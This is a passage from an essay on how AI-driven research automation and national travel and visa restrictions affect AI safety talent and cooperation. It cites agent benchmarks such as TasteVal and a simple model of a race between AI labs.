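The NeurIPS dispute has probably reduced contact between Chinese and foreign researchers a little, but there is no good evidence yet of a collapse. Chinese authors still wrote more than half the papers at a global AI conference, according to reporting from May 2026, though they must have submitted most of them before the dispute. China's rule that top AI staff need permission to travel is probably more damaging to safety talks. A professor like Yao can still meet foreign colleagues, but the engineers who train the models, and who know the most about what could go wrong, may not be able to.

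Safety knowledge can sometimes spread without researchers moving. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, similar to those of Western companies. Anyone can read it, but skills such as noticing that a test result is wrong are much harder to learn from a document.

The race model can be extended to estimate the value of shared safety knowledge. Suppose both teams learn methods that halve the amount by which safety lowers their scores, so that the score becomes c − s/2. By the same reasoning as before, the leader's safety level is then 2Δ/e. In the example, the leader's safety level rises from 0.5 to 1 without anyone moving, a larger increase than the leader got from hiring ten of the laggard's researchers. Real safety methods are unlikely to be so effective, and some also make models more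 capable. But the calculation suggests that a researcher who spreads good safety methods to both sides could reduce the risk more than one who widens the lead.

### Whether people will remain the bottleneck

All of this assumes that human researchers are scarce and hard to replace. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

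These percentages don't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does, because staff chose which tasks to hand over and probably chose ones that seemed suitable. On longer tasks, which would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes up to July needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing and agents taking on limited pieces of it.

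The decisions that people still make depend on judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of this judgement in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran everyone's experiments on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time each needed to reach a given score.

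The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, however much computing they used, doubled about every 15 months.

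The problems in TasteVal were tidier than those in most frontier research, with quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few problems this could be chance. The models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so this is not evidence that people are more inventive.

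TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, where models seem weaker. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature as it stood in 2025, then compared them with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches, though this test penalises good ideas that nobody pursued. Anthropic compared judgments more directly by asking models to choose which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The models agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

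This evidence could mean that a few experts will matter more than ever. Jaffe and Sherburn treat judgement as a multiplier on compute, so good judgement is worth more when it directs more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. A person who made all of that compute 10 percent more productive would be worth about $410 million a year. If agents do the routine work, that person can also direct far more experiments than before.

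The early history of computer weather forecasting fits this reading. In Sweden, the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had returned from America, had a fast computer, and in 1954 his group was producing forecasts for military exercises. Japan had an excellent group in Tokyo but no suitable computer until 1959, and Yang reports that almost a dozen of its graduate students left for American universities. If AI follows the same pattern, researchers will gather wherever the chips are, and a country with few chips will find it hard to keep its researchers, whatever its travel rules.

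Alternatively, researchers may come to matter less. If a model chooses experiments better than an expert and costs a thirtieth as much, anyone who can use the model has most of what the expert could offer. A travel ban would then fail to keep the expert's skill from a rival, and governments would gain more by controlling access to chips and model weights.

For now, the first reading is probably right about people who choose problems and direct large projects, and the second about people who mostly write code or tune known methods. The balance could shift quickly if models learn to choose problems as fast as they have learned to choose experiments. It may also differ between companies. A leading company that keeps its best models to itself can replace its own researchers sooner than a lagging rival can, so the rival would still gain a good deal from recruiting people the leader could easily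 spare. Restrictions on moves to a rival might therefore remain effective for longer than the leader's own use of AI would suggest.

Automation would also leave fewer people who could object. A company that needs 50 researchers instead of 1,000 has fewer who might resign in protest like Rotblat, write a report like Franck's or exchange views with a colleague in Beijing. This would weaken a safeguard even if the research went well.

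Restrictions on students would probably be the first to become ineffective in the AI race. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast. A student who started a doctorate in 2026 would still be at university then, so refusing the student a visa would do almost nothing to slow a rival in AI but would still harm other sciences.
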